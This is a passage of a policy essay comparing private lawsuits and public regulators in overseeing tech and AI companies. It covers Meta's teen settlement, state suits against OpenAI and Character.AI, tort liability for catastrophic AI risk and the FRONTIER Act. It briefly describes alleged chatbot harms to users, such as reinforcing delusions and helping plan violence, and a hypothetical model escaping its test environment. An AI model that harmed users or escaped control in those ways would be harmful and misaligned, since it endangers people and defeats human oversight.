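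The age checks also explain an unusual part of the release. Federal law restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, but a company may need such data to find those children and remove them. The attorneys general therefore gave up certain claims about children's privacy over the data Meta uses to do this, and Meta's promise to build the detection model depends on that release, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*. The trade makes practical sense, and the settlement limits how long Meta may keep most of the data, but the officials made the trade for children whose parents had no say in it.

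Published accounts of the terms mention no rule specifically for AI chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino he had hoped for a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, which his state had won in court. The two-hour limit may indirectly restrict a chatbot inside Instagram, but it does not affect what the chatbot may discuss with a 13-year-old in that time.

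Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also handled the Incognito case, signed the judgment on the day the parties filed it. Meta has six months from then to make most of the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the deadline is in late February 2027. It is too early to tell whether the changes will reduce teenagers' use.

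### An auditor whose reports the public may not see

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that the auditor has strong powers to investigate but weaker powers to make Meta act on the findings. The auditor can question Meta's staff, inspect its systems, raw data and internal documents, and take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

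This is much more than class counsel obtained in most of the private settlements described above. SafeRent, for example, only certifies its own compliance to the lawyers who sued it. Swift (2026) reported that Meta whistleblowers considered the auditor a key part of the deal and that New Mexico had not managed to get one in its court order.

Two features may weaken the audits. Meta must approve the choice of auditor, and a firm that hopes Google and TikTok will hire it under similar settlements has a reason to avoid a reputation for harshness. The states also appear to have to keep the audit reports confidential, as Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix. Parents could know that Meta must identify teenagers accurately but never learn how often it fails, and voters could not easily judge whether the attorneys general had acted on the reports. Publishing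 error rates and average time spent, with users' details removed, would fix much of this.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted the settlement to require results. He said someone independent should measure the harm young people experience. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice, the auditor and the committee will assess both whether Meta has introduced the features and whether they work. That partly meets Béjar's proposal, but Meta can comply with a two-hour limit even if teenagers' sleep does not improve.

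### The clause that reaches Meta's rivals

About $5.3 billion of the money, and the strictest limits, depend on what other companies do. To meet the conditions, YouTube, TikTok and Snap would all have to adopt equivalent rules, through a settlement, a state or federal law, or verified voluntary compliance. Google and TikTok would also each have to pay the states about $5.3 billion. Snap appears to be exempt from the payment condition, which applies only to companies with annual profits above $10 billion.

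| | Now | If rivals adopt equivalent terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours | One hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these limits last | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's payments | About $12bn | About $17.1bn |

Supporters can see the clause as a way to reach a common standard. Suppose a teenager who spends three hours a day on Instagram reaches the limit after two. If TikTok has no limit, they may spend the third hour there. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes the same point, that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, told Bansal and Hendrix that the clause could produce "something closer to a national baseline".

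Critics think Meta is using its own punishment against its competitors. Rossini called the arrangement a "recruitment device", and Calvert listed "regulatory capture via litigation" among the objections to the deal. Google and TikTok did not help choose the rules, and the limits will cost Meta less if its rivals have to follow them too. Three competitors that agreed among themselves to cap how long customers could use their products would risk an antitrust suit, but a court order or a state law can impose the same cap openly.

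Both readings have some truth, but the second overstates Meta's power. Google and TikTok can refuse and defend themselves in court, as Meta did for nearly three years. Meta urged them in an open letter to agree, even though it would then have to pay another $5.3 billion and accept tighter limits. Either Meta expects equal rules to be worth more than that, or it expects the companies to refuse and wants credit for asking.

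The more serious problem is that the clause leaves teenagers with weaker limits in the meantime. If an hour a day is the right limit for a 14-year-old, YouTube's policies are a poor reason for Instagram to allow two. A new app could also undo the stricter limits after they took effect. If a similar app kept at least 5 million teenage users for half an hour a day over four consecutive months, the condition of industry-wide adoption could fail. This protects Meta from an unregulated newcomer, but it would leave Instagram's users with weaker limits because of another company's success.

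The clause also gives the attorneys general a financial reason to press the other companies for these terms, even if the evidence against TikTok or YouTube supports different ones. If Google and TikTok accept, the states would collect about $16 billion more, counting Meta's extra payment. California's share of Meta's money alone would rise from $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion.

Under a second clause, if Meta agrees to stricter terms with any state in the settlement, the others get them within 30 days. If one of the states gives another company a better deal on comparable claims, that state must give Meta the same treatment. Sharing stricter terms protects small states with less bargaining power, but it also makes it harder for any state to improve on the deal. Suppose a new chatbot rule would cost Meta $2 million a year in one state and $200 million across all the states in the settlement. Meta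 might have conceded it to one determined attorney general, but now it would have to weigh the cost everywhere. New Mexico's chatbot ban will not spread this way, because a court imposed it and New Mexico is not in the settlement.

By early December no other company had publicly accepted terms equivalent to Meta's. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, was due to go to trial against TikTok in the autumn, and Pennsylvania's attorney general promised after the Meta deal that "we will not stand down".

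### Whose agents the attorneys general are

An attorney general does not earn a percentage of a settlement, so the fee conflicts described earlier mostly disappear. Voters replace the judge and the class as the main check. An official who wants re-election gains from a large headline figure, much as the Incognito lawyers stood to gain from a large valuation, but gains little from stronger audit powers that few voters will read about. The California announcement put $17 billion in its headline, although only about $12 billion is certain. If Meta pays that $12 billion in equal yearly amounts, it is worth about $9.3 billion today at a 5 per cent discount rate. Rossini put even the full $17 billion at roughly 1 per cent of Meta's expected revenue over the decade.

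The trial date explains well enough why the settlement came ten weeks before the November elections. The number of signatories was also a safeguard, because a deal that served one official's campaign would have had to satisfy 50 others, from both parties, with different voters to please.

The court approved the consent judgment faster and with less scrutiny than a class action settlement gets. The judge must find a consent judgment "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy, according to the two sides' *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). That test at least mentions the public, which Rule 23(e) does not. But the motion's argument for the deal takes up only about a page, and because the judge approved it the same day, nobody outside the negotiations had a chance to object. In Bartz, final approval came almost eleven months after the settlement.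 Judge Gonzalez Rogers did know the case well, having managed it since 2023 and heard the first days of the trial.

The money goes to the states, not to the teenagers or their parents. States can spend it on youth mental health, after-school programmes and similar work. In California, the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of the money, which the settlement earmarks for preventing or treating harm connected with social media. *South Dakota attorney general urges beefed-up consumer protection* (Hult, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Marty Jackley, wants lawmakers to allocate his state's $53 million but hopes some of it will strengthen consumer protection. His own office does that work, so he has an interest in the choice, although more enforcement could also benefit residents.

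Meta's consent judgment resembles the Google settlements that paid charities. The large difference is that teenagers harmed by Meta's apps can still sue for themselves, while class members in the Google cases lost their claims.

Fee conflicts can return when a state hires a private firm on contingency, as several did in the tobacco litigation of the 1990s. Suppose a state can choose between $100 million and $80 million plus a ban on personalised feeds for teenagers. A firm with a 15 per cent fee earns $3 million less if the state takes the ban, while a salaried government lawyer earns the same either way. But contingency fees also let a small state sue a company that could outspend its whole legal department. The state can limit the conflict by keeping its own lawyers in charge of any settlement, or by paying the firm by the hour for work on conduct terms such as the ban.

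Private firms seem to have played a small part in the federal case against Meta. Government lawyers signed the joint motion for nearly all of the 29 states that had sued in federal court. Douglas Chin, a special deputy attorney general at the Honolulu firm Starn O'Toole Marcus & Fisher, signed for Hawaii alongside lawyers from the attorney general's office. The motion does not give the firm's fee terms, so it is unclear whether the firm worked on contingency. The other 18 states in the settlement were not parties to the motion, and some may also have had outside lawyers.

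### What juries and judges gave other plaintiffs

Two other 2026 cases show what Meta risked by going to trial. In Los Angeles, in the case that Snap and TikTok settled just before trial, a jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed products that contributed to a girl's mental health problems. It awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. In August, a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a legal wrong more often associated with pollution, and added $567 million.

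| | Los Angeles plaintiff | New Mexico | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from Meta | $4.2m | about $942m | about $12bn guaranteed |
| Money per resident | Not applicable | about $440 | about $42 |
| Chatbot rule for minors | None | Ban on romantic and sexualised chats | None reported |
| Independent auditor | None | None | For five years |
| Status | Meta is appealing | Meta is challenging the rulings | In force |

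New Mexico won more than ten times as much per resident as the states in the multistate deal, and a rule on chatbots that 47 other states did not get. But Meta is still fighting those rulings, and in April it threatened to withdraw its apps from the state rather than comply with a court order. A company can withdraw from a state of 2 million people much more easily than from most of the country. The states in the multistate deal accepted less money in exchange for certainty, and its terms already bind Meta without any appeal.

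EPIC pointed out that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. If about 2,900 individuals each won what the Los Angeles plaintiff did, Meta would owe them as much as it guaranteed the states. This is only a rough measure of the pressure on Meta, because lawyers usually try strong cases first and many later plaintiffs would win less or nothing. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's attempt to "stop the bleeding" from these lawsuits would not work.

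### Whether private suits made the deal possible

The states filed their complaint in October 2023, and Gonzalez Rogers handled it alongside the private and school-district suits she was already managing. According to EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, obtained through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The states and the private plaintiffs probably saved time by sharing a judge and evidence. The Los Angeles verdict also showed that a jury would hold Meta responsible for its design.

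The states would still have had a strong case without the private suits. They began investigating in 2021, before the private cases came together, and attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. The threat of penalties in the hundreds of billions came from the consumer protection and children's privacy laws the states were enforcing, not from injured teenagers' claims. The New Mexico verdict, probably the clearest warning to Meta, also came from a public suit. Private litigation most likely brought the settlement sooner and on better terms, but it does not seem to have been essential.

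Like a private settlement, a public one can cut off evidence. Rossini noted that the trial would have put more of Meta's internal documents and testimony on the record. The settlement ended the trial after about a week. Meta will help set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. Researchers may learn more about teenagers from that data, but it will not show what Meta's managers knew.

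### Attorneys general turn to chatbots

Attorneys general have since made similar arguments against AI companies. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Oregon sued on 17 November, according to Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026).

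Eight states filed the October suits, while 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. All eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, so a settlement would not get the same scrutiny from both parties as Meta's unless more states joined. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the eight states share counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. This suggests that an outside firm is involved. If it works on contingency, it will have more reason to seek money than changes to ChatGPT.

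OpenAI replied that it wanted policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A settlement could offer that with a clause like Meta's, but the clause would be harder to apply to chatbots. Three rivals account for most of what Meta's clause needs to cover, but small developers can build a companion chatbot on a free model. A rule that waited for all of them would never take effect, and one that covered only the largest companies could send teenagers to the least careful developers.

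On 23 November, 42 attorneys general went to court over Character.AI's plan to auction its platform and its users' private chats. The sale covers more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Character.AI had told users it would not sell their personal information. Under the proposed terms, a buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete a user's chats on request. The auction was due on 1 December.

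## Private lawsuits compared with public regulators

The 42 attorneys general who went to court over Character.AI's auction could act for millions of account holders without finding a client or getting a class certified. But private lawyers had sued the same company more than a year before any state did. Legislators writing AI laws have to decide whether to rely on public regulators or private lawyers, and whether one can correct the other's faults.

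### What private lawsuits add

The legal scholars Stephen Burbank, Sean Farhang and Herbert Kritzer set out the usual case for private lawsuits in *Private Enforcement* (2013). Private suits bring in money that no legislature has to raise, use what victims know, and continue when officials lose interest. The scholars also list drawbacks, including judges with little policy expertise, contradictory rulings, and suits that disrupt an agency's efforts to win a company's cooperation.

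The FTC had about $425 million in 2024 to police competition and consumer protection across the economy. The Bartz settlement alone was three and a half times that amount.

The SafeRent case shows why it helps that private lawsuits don't depend on officials. In 2023 the federal government backed the tenants' disparate-impact suit. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but tenants could still bring them.

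Victims' knowledge matters less with AI than it does elsewhere. A rejected tenant cannot see how her debts affected her score, and most people in Clearview's database don't know they are in it. Discovery makes up for some of this, as when it exposed the fields in Google's logs that marked browsing as private. But a company can sometimes avoid discovery. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) describes a libel suit in which a federal judge ordered OpenAI to name the members of its corporate entities so that he could check whether the case belonged in his court. OpenAI went back to state court instead.

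AI can also make group suits easier to bring. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as one class, because individual managers had made the pay and promotion decisions. If one program had ranked all the staff, a single expert could have tested it for bias on behalf of the whole class. Chatbots make group suits harder to bring, partly because developers often add randomness, so two people who ask the same question may get different advice.

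A legislature can influence which effect prevails by choosing what to forbid. Downloading pirated books affected every listed owner in much the same way, so the authors in Bartz could sue together. Claims that a model reproduces lyrics are harder to bring as a group, because each depends on the song, the request and the answer. Group suits also matter more when the evidence is technical. An injured person with an $80,000 claim can sue alone if the case costs $20,000, but not if hiring experts to examine the model raises the cost to $150,000.

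### Settlements without rulings, and rulings that come late

Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, made the classic objection to settlement in *Against Settlement* (1984), where he compared it to plea bargaining. He argued that the poorer side may accept too little because it needs the money now, that lawyers may agree to terms their clients would not, and that a judge who never heard the evidence is badly placed to enforce or change the terms later. He thought courts exist to interpret public values and give them force, and that settlements stop them from doing so.

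The loss he described is real in Clearview and Bartz, where settlements would leave or have left important questions open. But under his alternative, plaintiffs would have to risk their compensation to get the public an answer. A trial may also change less than he hoped, as in Rodriguez, where users won $425.7 million but no limits on Google's conduct. His objection isn't a reason to prefer public officials either, since they also settle, as the states did when they ended their trial against Meta after about a week.

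Court rulings may come too late to matter. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries but was still far from a decision. In the meantime, investment grew so large that a judge would find it very hard to rule that training on freely available text is unlawful. Delay therefore favours whatever companies are already doing. In health care, however, delay can discourage the use of AI, because a hospital unsure of its liability may avoid the tools.

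Wilf-Townsend would rely more on agency rules, clear safe harbours, independent verifiers and faster court procedures. But legislatures and agencies are also slow. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Lawmakers replaced it in May with one based on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts can also choose to act quickly, as when Anthropic won an early injunction against the Defense Department's attempt to label it a supply chain risk.

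### Rules that nobody voted for

The economist Kip Viscusi edited *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), which drew heavily on the 1998 tobacco settlement. The cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. The companies covered the cost by raising prices, so smokers paid what amounted to a tax that no legislature had passed. Viscusi objected that lawyers and companies had made tax and regulatory policy without the public process that such policy normally requires.

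Elected officials made that deal, so the problem can arise with them as well as with private lawyers. It arises whenever the people who will live under the terms have no way to comment on them. The same problem arose when Meta's settlement set conditions for what YouTube, TikTok and Snap must do.

Solow-Niederman agrees that lawsuits regulate AI, but does not conclude that they should stop. She examined 14 generative AI suits filed by October 2023. Most were in one federal district in northern California, and many of the plaintiffs were well-resourced authors, artists or companies. A few judges could therefore set rules for everyone based on unusual facts. For example, one exhibit in a suit by the picture agency Getty Images was an AI-generated photograph of two footballers with merged arms. A judge might react to its ugliness, which has little to do with copyright.

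She proposes narrower rulings and, surprisingly, more lawsuits from a wider range of people, so that no single case dominates. One case she worried about involved a legal search tool trained on a rival's summaries. The judge ruled narrowly in 2025, rejecting the fair use defence but noting that generative AI was not before him. Settlements make it harder to bring more lawsuits, because a class release can bar most of the people who might have sued next.

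### Suits over harmless errors

Other critics object to the profit motive in private lawsuits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the centrist Progressive Policy Institute, Goldberg and Hansen argued that only government lawyers should enforce new AI rules. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies.

Critics of private lawsuits mainly cite the Illinois biometric law. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that people could sue under it without showing actual harm. Plaintiffs filed 9 cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after, and more than 200 in the year after that. The restaurant chain White Castle faced possible damages of $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees without the right paperwork. This is a serious criticism of the original law, and the legislature has since limited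 each person to one recovery.

They also cite a study that put the average payout at $506 for each plaintiff and $11.5 million for the lawyers. These figures are less damaging than they look, because they compare one person's share with the pay of a whole legal team. If the lawyers took a third of a $34.5 million fund, which is an ordinary fee, they would receive $11.5 million, and about 45,000 class members would get $506 each. The study also came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

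Goldberg and Hansen prefer the approach of California's attorney general, who told companies about privacy violations and let them fix the problem. He said in 2021 that 75 per cent of those companies fixed it. This saves money when the violation is an honest mistake. But a company that expects a warning without a penalty has less reason to comply before it gets one.

R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* makes a free-market argument against litigation, claiming that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on injury claims goes to lawyers and administration. Fitzpatrick's estimate for class settlements was 15 per cent, but it left out defendants' costs. R Street's stronger point is that litigation reveals little about how to avoid the next accident and often keeps useful information confidential, as the Character.AI settlements did.

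The think tank R Street would rely on disclosure rules that scale with risk, supervised trials of new products, and industry-written standards that courts enforce. The same agency problem could arise there, because the companies that write a standard will have to pay to meet it. R Street also warns that lawsuits will overwhelm developers, while noting that arbitration and class certification keep many injured people out of court. Both can be true, and the worst outcome would be for companies to settle weak claims because they are a nuisance while strong claims never get a hearing.

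### When regulators fail

Public enforcement has its own agency problem. Officials may come to favour the companies they oversee, because they depend on them for information and sometimes for their next job. Economists call this regulatory capture. Officials can also yield to pressure from other officials. After the White House intervened, Tennessee's legislature gutted a bill on the most advanced AI models, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Missouri's bill on liability for AI met resistance because it might have cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money, a threat that can't be used against a private plaintiff.

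A change of government can also lead a regulator to oppose rules it might once have welcomed. In July 2026, with only two commissioners voting, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law.

The table compares the options on five tests. It puts agencies and attorneys general in separate columns because an attorney general who settles a lawsuit bargains much like private lawyers do.

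| Test | Class action | Attorney general's suit | Agency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is represented | People who already have a claim | A state's residents, including future users | Nobody is a client, but anyone can comment |
| Expertise | Hired for one case | Hired or shared between states | Permanent staff, if the budget allows |
| Speed | About one to four years to reach terms | About one to three years | Often several years, sooner in an emergency |
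| Openness | Terms public, bargaining private | Terms usually public, bargaining private | Draft, comments and reasons public |
| Changing the rule later | Usually needs both sides or a judge | Usually needs both sides or a judge | A new round of comments |

In the cases above, neither private plaintiffs nor public regulators were clearly faster. Authors reached terms with Anthropic within about a year of suing, while the Clearview class took more than four years. The Justice Department took little more than a year with RealPage, and the states took nearly three years with Meta, after an investigation that began in 2021.

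The largest difference is that public regulators are more open to outside comment. EPIC could file comments on the FTC's proposed statement even though it opposed the whole idea, while teenagers and parents had no such chance with the Meta judgment.

The power to revise rules is useful for AI because the technology changes quickly. A settlement that limits one feature may be pointless two years later, and a judge will normally alter a consent order only after a significant change in circumstances. Most of the conduct terms in these cases expire, which is a crude way to handle the problem. An agency can rewrite its rule, but a new administration can use the same power to repeal a good one.

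### Harms that have no plaintiff yet

A lawsuit for damages needs someone who has already been hurt. Goldberg and Hansen quote an example from the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, in which a woman drives home near a reckless driver and arrives safely. She was put at risk but has no damages claim. A developer that releases a dangerous model and happens to avoid disaster is in the same position as the reckless driver. Federal courts can sometimes order a defendant to stop conduct that threatens imminent harm, but a plaintiff would struggle to show that an AI catastrophe is imminent.

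Liability after the event is also too weak, because a developer can lose only what it owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss from lawsuits is at most $10 million, or 1 per cent of the harm. After a severe enough disaster, there may be no working courts to hear the claims.

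Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers pay for the larger risk when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose the same project has a 5 per cent chance of a minor accident, in which a model escapes its test environment and does $10 million of damage before staff stop it. A developer that anticipated $20 billion in punitive damages for that accident would face an expected cost of $1 billion, which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable for abnormally dangerous work and require them to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect a project before it started.

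Relying on private lawsuits is appealing because no official has to decide which models are safe. Instead, the developer, who knows most about the project, compares the expected damages with the cost of more safety work.

This approach faces serious objections. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that the law would have to change. The award in this example is 2,000 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. But it has also let courts consider the harm that was likely to result, which gives Weil some support. Jurors would have to estimate the odds of an event that has never happened. If they put the odds of the catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, the right award would fall from $20 billion to $2 billion. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide small accidents,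 and the method fails completely if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe.

These problems mean that tort law can supplement public rules on catastrophic risk but not replace them. An agency can require precautions before anyone is hurt. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would take this approach, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and to which a model materially contributed by helping with certain weapons, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed verifiers to assess their precautions. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

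The developers would choose and pay the verifiers, much as Meta helps to choose its auditor. To address this conflict of interest, the bill lets the government license the verifiers and asks Congress's watchdog to report each year on their independence from the industry. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development would have to hire a verifier. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would be exempt, and officials could exempt even more companies by raising the thresholds. Weil's proposal avoids this gap because it depends on risk rather than company size.

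### Who may sue under the new AI laws

Many recent AI laws keep private plaintiffs out.

| Law | Subject | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Anyone injured by a violation |
| New York's companion law (2025) | Companion chatbots | Attorney general |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the most advanced models | Attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers |
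| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Developers of the most advanced models | Attorney general |
| Texas's AI governance act (2025) | Certain harmful uses of AI | Attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers of the most advanced models | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

Under SB 243, an injured person can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, along with legal fees and a court order. The Illinois biometric law creates similar incentives, but SB 243 requires a plaintiff to have suffered an actual injury. Goldberg and Hansen wrote that state AI bills with private rights of action had failed, but California's governor signed SB 243 the same month they published. Its injury requirement addresses much of their complaint.

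The pattern in the table makes some sense, because a child who forms a harmful attachment to a chatbot is an obvious plaintiff. When a developer leaves a chapter out of its safety plan, no particular person is hurt, so an official has to act. But this leaves enforcement of the laws about the worst risks to the officials most exposed to political pressure, and employees are the only private people who can sue under those laws.

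Congress has considered broader rights to sue. The draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to reduce foreseeable harms and let private people sue, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. R Street criticised another federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, arguing that its open-ended duties would make developers too cautious.

A right to sue can be of little use to someone who has agreed to arbitration, a private process in which users usually have to bring their claims alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state rules against contracts that ban class actions. This helps explain who brings the largest cases. Authors whose books Anthropic downloaded and people whose photographs Clearview copied had not signed anything, whereas an app's users normally accept its terms.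 A child may be able to cancel such a contract, but the family may have to argue over that before a court hears the case.

Lawyers have resisted arbitration clauses by filing thousands of claims at once. In 2020 Judge Alsup, who later handled Bartz, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers. At $1,900 a case, the company would have owed about $9.5 million in fees before anyone heard the first claim. Arbitration providers have since lowered their fees for mass filings, which weakens the tactic. Arbitration clauses don't bind public officials, who never signed the contracts. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a federal agency could seek money for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate.

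### Federal attempts to override state laws

State laws create many of the rights that private lawyers and state attorneys general enforce, and the federal government has spent a year trying to override some of those laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that directed the U.S. attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January, set up the team to bring those challenges.

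On 24 April the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law. This was the first time the federal government had joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. Legally, the department's task force changes no company's obligations until a judge grants relief, as the law firm Baker Botts had pointed out in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. But Colorado's retreat suggests that a lawsuit can influence a legislature without a ruling, just as it can push a company to settle.

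Republican and Democratic states kept legislating on AI, as Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. The White House let some states go ahead with rules to protect children from companion chatbots, according to MultiState.

A lasting override of state AI laws would probably need a statute. In June, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the draft as written but thought a narrower override with stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

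The sponsors moved in that direction with the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the override after seven weeks of comments, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports connected with catastrophic risk. It would mainly displace laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws.

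By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan called for a federal version that would displace only weaker state laws. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, as Smith noted, which improves that version's chances, but the president could still veto it.

The bill would affect public enforcers much more than private ones, because attorneys general enforce most of the laws it would displace. The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI rely on general product liability and negligence law, which the bill would leave alone. If Congress overrode the state laws and a later administration chose not to enforce the federal one, private suits under general law would become the main check on developers. Those suits are least suited to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

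### Adding a public check to private suits

David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, proposed in *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013) that agencies could screen private suits, join them, take them over or stop them. The closest existing example is the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue contractors who defraud the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered. The Justice Department reviews each case and decides whether to take it over. It has historically taken over about a quarter of them or fewer, and those have produced most of the money. The department may pick the strongest cases, so this does not prove that its help increases the amount recovered.

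An agency acting as gatekeeper could stop a reverse auction between rival lawyers and represent future users. But it would also weaken the best argument for private enforcement, since an administration opposed to disparate-impact cases could have shut down the SafeRent suit. It would be safer to let the agency object publicly and require the judge to respond, without giving the agency a veto.

Federal law already has the beginnings of such a system. Since 2005, a company that proposes a class settlement in federal court has had to notify the US attorney general and the relevant state officials within ten days of filing it. The judge cannot give final approval until 90 days after the notice. Officials do not have to reply, and when they do, the results are mixed. The trial judge approved the Clearview deal despite the attorneys general's objections. In Google's location history case, Judge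 Davila counted officials' silence in the settlement's favour, although they may not have had time to read the notice.

It would help if judges gave no weight to officials' silence about a settlement and answered any official's objection in writing. A shared office could also read settlement notices for all the states. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the Bartz and RealPage settlements would have raised about $1.9 million, enough to pay several lawyers and a technical expert for the office.

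Tying lawyers' fees to verified results would address conduct terms that sound valuable but achieve little. Under the 2005 law, when a settlement pays the class in coupons, any percentage fee on them must already depend on the coupons that people actually use. Judge Gonzalez Rogers offered a similar arrangement for Google's advertising control, but the lawyers turned it down. Such arrangements delay payment, and a small firm that has already waited four years may not be able to wait two more, so it may avoid these cases. Holding back only part of the fee, as the judge in Bartz did, would be easier for small firms to bear.

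Filing conduct terms publicly would help most with individual injury suits and deals between companies, where outsiders may never learn what a product's maker promised. The names of injured people and the sums they received could stay private. Drug companies already have to send certain patent settlements to the FTC and the Justice Department, under a 2003 law aimed at deals that keep cheaper medicines off the market. The FTC counted 40 potentially harmful deals in the 2012 financial year and 14 in 2015. The fall followed a 2013 Supreme Court ruling that exposed such deals to antitrust challenge, so filing alone does not explain it. But without the filings, the FTC would have struggled to count the deals or choose which to challenge.

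Independent monitors would replace the kind of self-certification used in the SafeRent settlement, but their record is uneven. A 2012 FTC settlement required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy programme. The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported that the programme was working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had wrongly obtained its users' data. Assessors have little reason to look for trouble when the company chooses and pays them and their full reports stay confidential. A judge or agency could instead choose the monitor, bill the company and publish the main findings.
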